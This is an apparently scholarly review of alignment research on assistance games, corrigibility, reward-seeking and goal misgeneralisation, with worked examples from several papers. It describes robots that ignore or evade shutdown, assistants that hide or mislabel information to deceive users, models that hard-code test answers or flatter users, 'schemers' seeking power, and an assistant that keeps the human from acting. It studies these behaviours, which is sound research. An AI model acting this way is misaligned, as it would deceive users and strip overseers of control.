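Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers, has made a more general case for this approach. Russell (2019) distinguishes *intelligent* machines, which are likely to achieve their own objectives, from *beneficial* machines, which are likely to achieve ours. The standard approach to AI is to build an intelligent machine and give it an objective, which works only if the objective is right. In Russell's example, a social media algorithm that maximises clicks might learn what people want, but it might also change people so that they become easier to predict, and a better algorithm would produce a worse result.

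Russell proposes three principles in place of a fixed objective: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its information about them comes from human behaviour. He argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that if people can't state their objectives completely and correctly, a machine obliged to pursue those objectives must be uncertain about them. This uncertainty makes the machine depend on the human to find out what to do.

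The best-known consequence is that an assistant can have a reason to leave its off switch alone even if no one programmed it to. Suppose the assistant is considering an action that helps the human, worth +1, with probability *p*, and otherwise does harm, worth −1. Acting at once is worth 2*p* − 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the assistant waits and the human knows whether the action is good, she allows a good action and switches the assistant off before a harmful one, so waiting is worth *p*. At *p* = 0.6, acting is worth 0.2 and waiting is worth 0.6.

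The reason to wait weakens as the assistant becomes surer. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e. This beats acting at once only if *e* is less than 1 − p. An assistant that is 95% sure should therefore ignore a human who errs more than one time in twenty, provided the 95% is accurate, but doing so is dangerous if it isn't.

Uncertainty about the reward can also give an agent reason to keep its options open. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) analyses an assistance game in which the agent learns nothing about the true reward until a known time and then learns it exactly. The agent's best policy trades off expected reward before that time against the ability to pursue many possible reward functions afterwards.

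*How to make AI that works, for us*, a popular account of this framework in BBC Science Focus, claims that machines that solve such a problem are guaranteed to benefit us. One of its premises is that the human acts "(roughly)" in accordance with her preferences. Much of the criticism concerns how far her actions can depart from her preferences before the guarantee fails.

### When the assistant's model is wrong

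An assistant with a wrong model of how people behave can be worse than no assistant. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies simulated humans who are still learning which levers they like. An assistant that knew how these humans learned helped them. But an assistant that assumed they already knew their preferences and made only random mistakes sometimes left them worse off than if they had acted alone, presumably because it mistook early experiments for settled preferences.

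*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that a robot can become impossible to correct even when its human behaves sensibly. In one example, a human and a robot are building a shape from four blocks and have stacked the first two. They can finish a square by putting both remaining blocks at the side, or an L-shape by putting one at the side and one on top. The human moves next. She wants the square, but the robot assigns that a probability of 20%.

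She puts a block at the side. The robot assumes she is an expert who ignores it. Such an expert would always start at the side to build the square, and would start there half the time to build the L-shape, since either block could come first. The posterior for the square is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third. The robot still considers the L-shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If she had started on top, the robot would have been certain of the L-shape and put its block at the side. No move gets her the square, however rational the robot assumes she is. The same happens whenever the robot's prior for the square is below one third.

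Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that expects the human to teach it. A teacher who wanted the L-shape would put her block on top, because that would leave the robot in no doubt. If she puts it at the side instead, the robot can infer that she wants the square, whatever it believed before. They prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies after one round in games where the human can signal every goal without losing any reward.

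The proof covers a narrow class of games, and the demonstration covers only this one. The solution also replaces one assumption about the human with another, that she knows the convention. Someone who wants the L-shape but doesn't know it might well start at the side, and the robot would build her a square. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives them more control over the outcome. This seems right mainly for people who get a second try and can learn the convention.

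The reward function the robot uses to interpret θ can be wrong as well. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The human recommends actions, but the robot decides which to take. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the human and a safe one is worth 1. The robot should learn θ from her advice and take the risky action only if θ is 0. But one robot in ten has a sign error in its code and calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ.

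The risky action is worth 2 or 54 to the faulty robot, both more than 1, so the robot prefers it whatever it learns about θ. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Even if she got the maximum of 2 in every other game, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 2.5 = −0.6.

An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. Carey's robot assumes that the human nearly always recommends the best action and occasionally slips. To the faulty robot, carrying on looks better than shutting down whether θ is 0 or 1, so it treats an order to shut down as a slip and learns nothing about θ from it. Hard-coding the robot to obey does help, because the human can recommend the safe action and then shut the robot down if it ignores her, which gives an average of 0.9. But the faulty robot will take a route on which nobody can switch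 it off if there is one. Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes healthy robots shut themselves down too. A reward that exactly offsets what the robot loses by shutting down fails if avoiding the switch brings even a trivial gain.

Carey points out that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorems about off switches assume that the robot has the correct posterior over θ, so his examples don't contradict them. A defender could say that the faulty robot wasn't uncertain enough, since it gave no probability to an error in its reward function. Carey answers that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that might matter, and nobody can compute a posterior over all possible worlds and values. Designers would have to use approximations, which can also contain errors.

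Another suggestion is for the robot to obey for a trial period, check whether its model predicted the human's orders, and defer permanently if it didn't. Carey imagines a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. Because it treats the two as the same action, it concludes that it predicted the human's choice correctly every time, and after the trial it carries out the bad one forever.

Carey made up the sign error and its 10% frequency, so the example shows that such failures are possible but not that they are common. He wants a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that the rest of the system has no incentive to disable, and he thinks it is feasible to describe such a system within CIRL. This would give up some of the approach's original appeal, which was that obedience would follow from uncertainty without dedicated code.

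### What the assistant lets the human see

CIRL assumes that both players see the whole state of the world, but the user of a coding assistant sees little of what it does. Emmons and colleagues studied assistance games in which each player sees only part of the world, and asked whether an assistant that fully shares the human's reward would ever keep information from her.

In some cases, sharing the human's reward makes an assistant more open. Suppose the assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. The human then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only when the installation succeeded and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore turns logging on, although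 this exposes its failures. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with training on human ratings, which can reward a model for hiding error messages. Because the assistant in the assistance game shares the human's reward, it gains nothing from a good rating that she would withdraw if she knew more.

Even the best assistant sometimes hides things from the human. Emmons and colleagues say an action *interferes* with observation if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the reward but given the human more information. They find three incentives to interfere.

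An assistant can have an incentive to hide information from a human as a way of passing on what it knows. Suppose a human asks for a list of the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which of them are compatible with her other software. If it can't send her a message, it does best to delete the incompatible versions from the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if the assistant can send messages freely. They add that a human who knows the assistant's policy loses nothing, since she can tell from the shortened list which versions will work.

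Another incentive is to find out what the human wants. Suppose she is choosing between two computers with fast ordinary processors, but would much rather have one with fast graphics chips. The assistant could mislabel one as a graphics machine and watch which she picks. It would learn a preference that helps it choose for her later, but it would have to deceive her now. This incentive disappears if she and the assistant can communicate freely, because she can tell it what she wants.

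The last incentive comes from human error. The human must choose between two settings, one worth 0 and the other equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The assistant can give her a long manual, from which she learns which is better and by how much, or a short summary, from which she learns only which is better. Emmons and colleagues assume that she makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Her probability of choosing an option worth *u* over one worth 0 is eᵘ / (1 + eᵘ). With the summary, she knows only that the better option is worth 4 on average, so she chooses it 98% of the time, for an expected value of 3.93. With the manual, she chooses correctly 73% of the time when the difference is 1 and almost always when it is 7, for an expected value of 3.86. The assistant should therefore give her the summary.

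Free communication wouldn't obviously remove this last incentive, since neither player has private information. But the difference of 0.07 depends entirely on the assumed pattern of errors, and Emmons and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work. They also simulated a human choosing among five products, with an assistant that knew something about two of them. When the human chose almost at random, the best assistant hid four of the five, in effect making the choice for her. As she became more rational, hiding products wasted more of her knowledge, so the assistant did better to hide fewer.

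Interference helps the human in all these examples because the assistant has the right reward by definition, but she can't easily check that it does. She loses nothing if she knows the assistant's policy, but this is little reassurance with a large neural network, whose policy nobody knows in that sense. An assistant that was mistaken about her preferences could shorten the same list for bad reasons, and the result would look the same to her. Emmons and colleagues suggest that systems could disclose when they interfere and let users override the interference.

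### From the optimal agent to a trained one

All these results describe an agent that already plays optimally, and they give little guidance on how to produce one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that solving an assistance game exactly is impractical for realistic problems. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give what they describe as the first provably efficient algorithms for repeated games in which the assistant sees only the human's actions. But these algorithms are designed for the game and differ from the reward-driven weight updates that AI companies use.

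Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasise that their robot *knows* it is trying to maximise the human's reward. A designer can write that knowledge into the definition of a game, but a neural network starts without it and could acquire it only through training.

The same problem affects the reward. The robot's payoff is defined as R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), and in theory only the human has to know θ. But a training program has to compute the payoff in every episode, so it needs θ too. This is easy with simulated humans, because the program can set θ. With a real user, only she knows θ, so the developer has to use a grader's score instead of the true payoff. The best policy is then the one that earns the highest score from the grader, as in the bandit with the faulty camera.

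## The view that trained policies need not pursue any inferred reward

In both accounts so far, an ideal agent infers a reward and pursues it, though the accounts differ on which reward it would infer. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner rejects the shared assumption, arguing that a network can earn high reward throughout training without wanting reward or even having a concept of it.

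### What an update does

Turner's argument concerns policy-gradient algorithms, the family that AI companies mostly use on language models. In the simplest version, after the agent takes action *a* following history *h* and the episode earns a total reward R, the weights *w* change by

Δw = η · R · ∇ log π(a | h).

The last term is the direction to move the weights so that the action becomes more likely after that history, and η is a small constant that sets the step size. R only multiplies the step, so a reward of 10 moves the weights ten times as far as a reward of 1. Nothing in the formula makes the network represent R or aim at it.

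The update strengthens the computations in the network that produced the action. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. As the robot does this, its network is presumably processing the rubbish and the bin, so those computations grow stronger. A tendency to seek the button press would grow only if the network already had one and it contributed to the action. Turner compares the button press to the colour of the room. If the walls are blue, every success happens near blue walls, but nobody expects the robot to start seeking out blue walls.

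Turner disputes the objection that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that want it. If an agent gets a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. By the same reasoning, the agent would have to want both of those too. Evolution also selected for passing on genes, but few people make that their aim in life.

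Another objection is based on theorems that reinforcement learning converges to the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that these theorems' conditions don't hold in the real world. A robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. Even an intensely rewarding drug can't shape the habits of someone who never takes it. And an agent that already cares about clean floors, and understands that pressing its own reward button would make it care about the button instead, has a reason not to press it.

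The essay's conclusion is narrower than its title suggests. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A coding model that passes tests by hard-coding the expected answers doesn't clearly meet that definition, since it may just have a habit of making tests pass. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay, retracted his praise and later reinstated it, clarifying that the essay is compatible with reward-seeking and shows only that it doesn't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning. That seems the right reading of the general argument, although Turner also made the stronger prediction that reward would not be a trained agent's main motive.

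### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard example of a policy that earns its reward without pursuing it comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which ends the episode and earns 10 points, the only points available. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, with the coin always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

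Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent stays competent in a new setting but scores badly because it acts as if it were optimising some other reward. In CoinRun the reward was exactly what the designers wanted, whereas the bandit player with the faulty camera scored well on a reward that was wrong.

The agent might have been heading for the wall rather than just running right. The researchers could test this because their training method produces both an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates the reward still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The researchers then let agents pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an actor that followed it would have stopped there. The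 agents reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time.

The critic is the closest thing these agents have to an internal estimate of reward, and the actor's behavior didn't follow it. This supports Turner's view more directly than the missed coins do. But the mismatch isn't very surprising, because the algorithm uses the critic to compute updates during training, not to choose moves.

A toy calculation suggests why a habit of running right might outweigh a tendency to move toward the coin. Let the agent's inclination to move right be *a* + *b* · *c*, where *c* is 1 if it can see a coin to its right, −1 if it can see one to its left, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a successful run takes 100 steps and the coin is in view for the last 20. Moving right is correct throughout, so the updates increase *a* on all 100 steps but *b* on only 20. If every update is the same size, *a* ends up five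 times as large as *b*. When the agent later sees a coin to its left, its inclination to move right is *a* − *b* = 4*b*, which is still positive, so it keeps running right.

Langosco and colleagues likewise expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the real goal or come up more often. In another of their games, an agent earned reward by opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth having. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was already carrying.

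More varied training helped agents learn the intended goal. When just 2% of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents went for the coin far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. A maze game required more variation. Agents trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner learned to head there, and agents still used location as a guide unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large region during training.

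The CoinRun experiment is consistent with the result that ideal meta-learners behave like Bayesian reasoners. Langosco and colleagues' agents had no memory, and even agents with memory would have had nothing to infer, because running right was optimal on every training level. Going for the coin was also optimal, but the experiment shows that these networks learned to run right.

It is also the observers who describe the agent as having the goal of running right. Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test for whether such a description is apt, which compares two explanations of a path τ through the game. If the agent is pursuing some unknown reward R, the probability of the path is

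p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · P(R).

The rival explanation is a "device", a fixed rule from observations to actions with no goal, and its probability is a similar sum over possible rules. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the agent explanation makes it more likely than the device explanation does. In a small gridworld, one policy competently went to the wrong place and another got stuck when its starting point changed. The test correctly classified the first as an agent and the second as a device. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so for CoinRun the claim about goals is based on watching what the agents do.

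### Habits and characters in language models

A language model could earn full reward on the mailing-list task in much the same way. Suppose this time that the tests do require the program to ignore capitalization. The model might convert every address to lower case because the code it learned from usually does, without considering the tests or the user. The program passes, and the update strengthens the habit. The model can still infer many other things, such as which file holds the addresses and why a command failed, but it doesn't need to infer what anyone wants or what earns the reward.

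Language models start reinforcement learning with many such habits from human text, and often with a character from earlier training, such as a conscientious assistant. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model tries first can determine what it learns. Suppose a model relies on conscientious habits in 90% of its attempts and on guessing at the tests in the other 10%. The conscientious habits then get nine times as much practice. If practice improves both at the same rate, the conscientious habits may become the better strategy before guessing has had much practice.

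On this view, a model that behaves well may be following habits that happened to agree with both the grader's criterion and the user's preferences in training, rather than pursuing either one. Where the criterion and the preferences differ, the model's behaviour depends on the habit. For example, a model that always converts text to lower case will please a user who wants case ignored, even if the tests count capitals as different, but it will annoy another user whose system distinguishes them.

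Training might also favour bad habits. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, by Alex Mallen, gives the examples of hard-coding the answers to particular tests and flattering the user. Mallen still considers a collection of such habits less worrying than a general desire for reward. A capable model with that desire has an incentive to find new ways of getting reward whenever they become available, whereas habits tuned to the training tasks are unlikely to produce a competent plan for something unprecedented.

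### Why selection might favour following the grader

Turner's robot starts out knowing nothing about rewards, so it has no thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. Turner has since acknowledged that language models are different. They have read about rewards, graders and how companies train AI before reinforcement learning begins. If a model recognises a training task, and reasoning about what the grader will check helps it score well, then by Turner's account the update strengthens that reasoning.

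*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), by Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, focuses on how training selects patterns of thought inside a model. In their account, a pattern leads to actions, the actions lead to a score, the score leads to a weight update, and the update determines how much influence the pattern has once the company releases the model. The patterns most likely to drive the released model are those whose actions in training do most to preserve them.

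Mallen sorts the patterns that could do this best into three groups, according to what they aim at. *Fitness-seekers* aim at the score, or at something very close to it in the chain, such as having influence after release. *Schemers* aim at something further along, such as long-term power, and pursue a high score as a means to it. *Kludges* are collections of aims that come earlier in the chain, such as making tests pass. If all three are perfectly adapted to training, they behave the same way during it.

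This concedes much of Turner's point, since selection for reward doesn't by itself favour a model that thinks about reward over a kludge that performs well enough. To show that training favours the former, the selection accounts also need the argument that a single rule useful in every environment gets more reinforcement than many local ones. Redwood Research, which published Mallen's longer treatment, says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

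The fix that worked in CoinRun gives another reason to take the possibility seriously. "Run right" fails as soon as training includes a level with the coin somewhere else, which designers can easily make. But as Højmark and colleagues argue, a model that correctly anticipates its grader scores well on whatever tasks the designers add, because the grader sets the score. Adding tasks might therefore eliminate one crude habit after another but leave the rule "do what the grader rewards" in place.

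Thinking about the grader may not help enough to justify the extra reasoning, though. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that a model that reasons about reward may still need the same local skill to do the task. If so, improving the skill directly and dropping the extra reasoning might work better. In the post's toy model, reward-seeking can prevail without any initial advantage if it improves faster than the local skill. Whether this happens in real training is an open question.

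Mallen also says that the selection model leaves out an AI's own reflection on its aims, which may turn out to be the main cause of its motivations. He compares this with people, whose motives owe much to culture as well as natural selection. He expects something similar once AI systems are coherent enough to influence one another over long periods.

### Longer and more varied training

The two sides disagree most clearly about the effects of longer training. Højmark and colleagues expect models to rely more on the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning continues, because this strategy works in many environments and a longer run gives a model more chances to discover it. They also expect models that know more about their own situation to discover it sooner. Turner expected agents to learn to care about the tasks first and to acquire at most a weaker, secondary interest in reward.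 On his account, more training of the same kind should mostly entrench what already works.

They are closer on the effect of varied training tasks. Turner grants that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thinking about reward, but he adds that it would equally strengthen doing the rewarded activities themselves. The CoinRun results fit both predictions. Agents trained on more varied levels pursued the coin, but the coin was both what the designers wanted and what triggered the reward, so the game can't show which of these a more capable agent would follow.

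Redwood Research describes a possible model that regards itself as a helpful assistant and tries to do what the user intends, but that training has led to believe users want whatever gets rewarded. It would act almost exactly like a reward-seeker but, unlike one, might improve if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

All these models can behave identically in training, so observing more of the same behaviour won't distinguish them. Reading their reasoning helps only to a degree, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it. Højmark and colleagues therefore define reward-seeking by what the model would do if its beliefs were different.

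For the mailing list, the test would use two copies of one model, both of which know that the user wants capitals ignored. One copy believes that the grader wants the same, and the other believes that the grader wants capitals to count. The task, files and request are the same for both. If the second copy writes the program the user doesn't want, its belief about the grader made the difference, and the model's good behaviour elsewhere may depend on what it expects the grader to reward. If the model runs on habit or follows the user, both copies should write the same program, and a researcher would also have to vary what the model believes about the user to tell those two explanations apart.

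## A learner trained inside an assistance game

The first two accounts differ on what a trained agent infers, but they may describe the same kind of agent. An assistance game with a fixed human model is a POMDP, so a developer could train an ordinary meta-learner on it, with a person's goal as the hidden task variable. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, did nearly that in *AssistanceZero*. Their experiments help determine whether the difference comes from the learner or from the training setup.

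### A house that only the human can see

The game takes place in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each containing air or one of nine types of block. A human and an assistant can move around, place blocks and break them. At the start of an episode, the program picks a house as the goal from a collection that people built for an earlier study. Only the human sees this house, so the assistant has to work it out from what she builds. More than 10⁴⁰⁰ houses are possible, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

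The house is θ, and the reward measures progress towards it. The program calculates the minimum number of placements and removals needed to turn the current world into the finished house. An action that lowers this number by one earns +1, and an action that raises it by one earns −1. Both players get the same reward, whoever acted.

The assistant's inputs include the blocks, the players' positions and who last changed each position. Like most language models in training, it does not receive the reward as an input. The training loop is otherwise the same as the meta-learner's.

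If the assistant estimates a probability *p* that a block belongs in a certain place, placing it there is worth about *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. The best assistant therefore builds mainly where it is more than half sure. It can dig a foundation while knowing very little about the house, but it has to watch the human longer before adding decorations.

### Why reward alone was not enough

Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant, a network with memory, using PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard policy-gradient algorithm. This is close to the recipe in RL². They then tested the assistant with a simulated human in 1,000 episodes, using houses it had not seen in training. Even the best of about 20 variants built only 7% of the house.

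| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

A Bayes-optimal policy for this game exists, but PPO didn't find it, probably because the reward was too noisy to learn from. The reward rose and fell with the human's actions, which the assistant barely controlled, and even a sensible guess sometimes lost a point. If an untrained assistant places blocks correctly one time in ten, each attempt loses 0.8 points on average, while standing still loses nothing. The assistant soon learns to stand still, so it never discovers that watching the human would improve its guesses.

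Laidlaw and colleagues' own algorithm, also called AssistanceZero, separates predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go and chess by combining a neural network with *tree search*, which tries out possible sequences of moves before choosing one. AlphaZero knows the rules of chess, but the assistant knows neither what the human will do next nor what will earn a reward. Its network therefore has four outputs, or *heads*:

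- the policy head suggests actions
- the value head estimates the reward still to come
- the goal head gives the probability of each type of block at each position in the house
- the human-action head predicts the human's next action

During training, the assistant simulates 100 continuations before each move. In a simulation it tries an action aᴿ, samples a human action aᴴ from the human-action head, adds both to the history to get h′, and estimates the reward by averaging over possible houses:

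R̂ = Σ_θ p̂(θ | h′) · R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).

The policy head then learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value head learns to match the rewards that followed. The goal head learns by minimising −log p̂(θ | h), which is small when the head gives the true house a high probability. This loss requires the true θ as a label for every step, which only a simulation can supply.

This assistant built 27% of the house and saved the simulated human 42 actions.

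### The learner and the setup

AssistanceZero gets the human's goal as a label, while a meta-learner gets only reward, but this difference doesn't change which policy is best. With the human model fixed, the best policy for both PPO and AssistanceZero is the one that earns the most reward given what the human has done so far.

The labels alone were not enough. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained several PPO assistants to predict the house as an extra task, but none built more than 3% of it; the prediction became useful when the assistant could plan with it.

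*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) found something similar with small networks that had to keep track of a hidden state. Training the network to predict the true state added almost nothing on simple tasks, where PPO already recovered the state from reward. It helped more on complex tasks and with a weaker algorithm. This suggests that labels for the true state mainly help training reach the best policy.

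AssistanceZero did better with memory, as the theory of meta-learning would predict. In a smaller set of runs, it built 25% of the house with memory and about 0% without it.

The result is also consistent with the third account, on which policies need not pursue an inferred reward. When Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search after training, the assistant still built 27%, choosing actions with the policy head alone, without the goal head's estimate. Both heads draw on the same internal layers, so the network may well use information about the house. But it could also have learned many building habits that depend on what the human does, such as starting a roof when she finishes a wall.

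The setup determines what the best policy is, and the learner largely determines how close training gets to it. AssistanceZero's hidden task variable is a human's goal because the program computes the reward from that goal. If the program computed the reward from something else, the same network and search would learn to track that instead.

### Paying the assistant only for its own blocks

Laidlaw and colleagues came across an example of this while trying to get PPO to work. To make the reward less noisy, they rewarded some assistants only for their own actions, not the human's. Their best PPO assistant was trained this way. They warn in a footnote that this approach no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous, since the assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from acting so that it can act instead.

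Suppose ten blocks remain, and the human and the assistant can each place one per step. Each step's reward counts 5% less than the previous step's, as in the paper's training. If they build together, they finish in five steps and the shared reward is worth about 9.0. If the assistant keeps the human away and builds alone, it takes ten steps and the reward is worth about 8.0, so with shared reward the assistant should let her build. If it were rewarded only for its own blocks, building together would be worth about 4.5 to it and building alone would still be worth about 8.0, so it should keep her away, provided this doesn't take too much effort.

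In both cases the assistant needs to know which house she wants, and its posterior could be the same. An agent can therefore infer a human's preferences accurately and still not act on her behalf, if knowing them helps it earn some other reward. The paper raises this as a risk but reports no case of it. The assistant in the paper built only 7% of a house, so it had little ability to displace the human.

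A designer can also leave the human's goal out of the reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) trains an assistant to increase the human's influence over what happens. It measures this influence as I(aᴴ; s⁺ | s), the mutual information between the human's current action and a later state, given the current state. If a door is locked and she ends up in the same room whatever she does, the mutual information is zero. If the assistant unlocks the door and she is equally likely to choose either room, it is one bit. The assistant can earn this reward without knowing which room she prefers.

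*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied a similar objective to coding assistants. In an 18-person study, participants preferred the resulting assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time, and it made 38% fewer suggestions. The 2024 paper also proves that more influence helps a human earn her own reward, but the proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world, which is a poor description of people who want specific things such as houses. The proof still shows that an assistant can be useful without inferring what anyone wants, if its reward doesn't require that inference.

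### Where the simulated humans came from

An assistant trained in simulation learns to interpret the humans in the simulation. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that what the assistant concludes from a human's action depends on that human's entire policy.

Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that a wall should be three blocks high, and the human adds a fourth. Someone who wanted four blocks would do this half the time, and someone who wanted three would do it only by mistake. If the simulated humans in training made this mistake 5% of the time, the assistant should now give the taller wall a probability of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%. If they made it once in a thousand times, the probability is 98%. An assistant trained with nearly perfect builders would therefore treat a real person's mistake as intentional.

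Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two were networks trained by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible. Three were networks trained to imitate recordings of five people over 18 episodes, half of which included a human assistant. The other three used piKL, which combines imitation with tree search so that the model tends to choose moves that a person might make and that also make progress.

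The efficient builders were by far the worst at predicting what people did. They also built too fast, finishing at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80% on average. The best imitator finished only 41%, probably because small mistakes led it into situations that weren't in the recordings. The piKL model trained on all 18 episodes finished 75% and predicted people's actions nearly as well as the best imitator.

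The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The piKL models produced the best assistants, and the efficient builders produced the worst. This ranking comes from simulations, and the recordings cover only five people.

Sixteen real participants then tested the AssistanceZero assistant trained with the piKL model. Each built one house several times: alone, with this assistant, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player who couldn't see the goal. Participants rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the participant broke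 one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

That behaviour is good evidence that the assistant responds to what a person wants, at least among houses like those in training. The comparison is less informative about other training methods. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test an assistant trained on human ratings, because a single Minecraft move is hard to judge by itself, and the imitation-trained assistant learned from very few recordings of expert help. The experimenters also chose the participants' houses, so θ was known even in the test with real people.

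### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how the method could work for language models. Messages would replace moves, and θ would be a written task description drawn from a large collection. A language model, perhaps fine-tuned on real chats, would read the description and play a user who wants that task done. The assistant would see only the conversation. At the end, another language model would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

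They expect the assistant to have a reason to ask questions, because it doesn't know the task at first, and to gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, because the judge knows the task.

The mailing-list request shows how this could help. Suppose the description reads "remove duplicate addresses, ignoring capitals", but the simulated user forgets to mention capitals. An assistant that asks about capitals gets the answer and a full score. It couldn't ask in ordinary training on a stored request, because there is no user to answer.

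But the judge is a grader, and a language model that grades from a description and a conversation can miss a bug or prefer a confident summary. The assistant then has an incentive to produce whatever the judge accepts. By contrast, the program in Minecraft compared two grids of blocks, so the reward couldn't depart from θ. Laidlaw and colleagues' argument about deception covers the simulated user. They assume that the judge, which they describe as equally powerful, is harder to fool.

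The description also covers only part of what a person wants. If it leaves out capitals, the simulated user has to make up an answer when the assistant asks about them, and the judge can't tell whether a real person would have given the same answer.

For coding, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest using a set of tests as θ, which makes the tests the simulated user's preferences by definition. If a programmer wrote a test that wrongly counted two addresses as separate when they differ only in capitals, the simulated user would want them counted separately too. An assistant could therefore learn to play this game perfectly and still give the woman with the mailing list the wrong program.

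One advantage of this version is that the simulated user's messages and the reward come from the same tests, so training shouldn't often reward the assistant for ignoring what the user says, as ordinary training can.

### Simulated users with hidden goals

Researchers have since trained language models in much this way. *EAU* (2026) describes a typical episode in which a simulated user makes an incomplete opening request and reveals its true intent only when asked. The assistant must repeatedly decide whether to ask or to act.

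*UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced eight environments of this kind and trained models on 3,426 tasks from seven of them. In one, the assistant elicits a traveller's preferences before recommending a booking. In another, it guesses what the user is thinking of. A language model plays the user, but the setup mostly uses fixed rules to check whether the assistant has completed the task, which avoids some of the problems with a judge. After initial imitation training, reinforcement learning more than doubled performance in some environments.

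One of the eight environments rewards the assistant for persuading the user to change her mind. The assistant still has to work out what she thinks and which arguments would persuade her, much as it has to work out a traveller's preferences, but here it uses what it learns to change her views. As with the assistant rewarded for its own blocks, this training isn't an assistance game because the assistant isn't trained on the user's own reward, even though the simulated user has a hidden state of mind.

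Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, came closest to the proposed recipe. Their simulated user had a short statement of intent, such as wanting to make a text more concise, and talked to a small language model for up to five turns. Two language models then scored the conversation, given its full text and the intent, and the average of their scores was the reward. The researchers varied only the simulated user. One version was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on what people had written in real chats.

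Training with the role-playing user raised the assistant's score with that user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants side by side on writing tasks, they chose the trained assistant over the original only 50.6% of the time. They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user over the original 58.1% of the time. On a benchmark of real requests, using a larger model for the fine-tuned user significantly improved the assistant's results, but using a larger model for the role-playing user did not.

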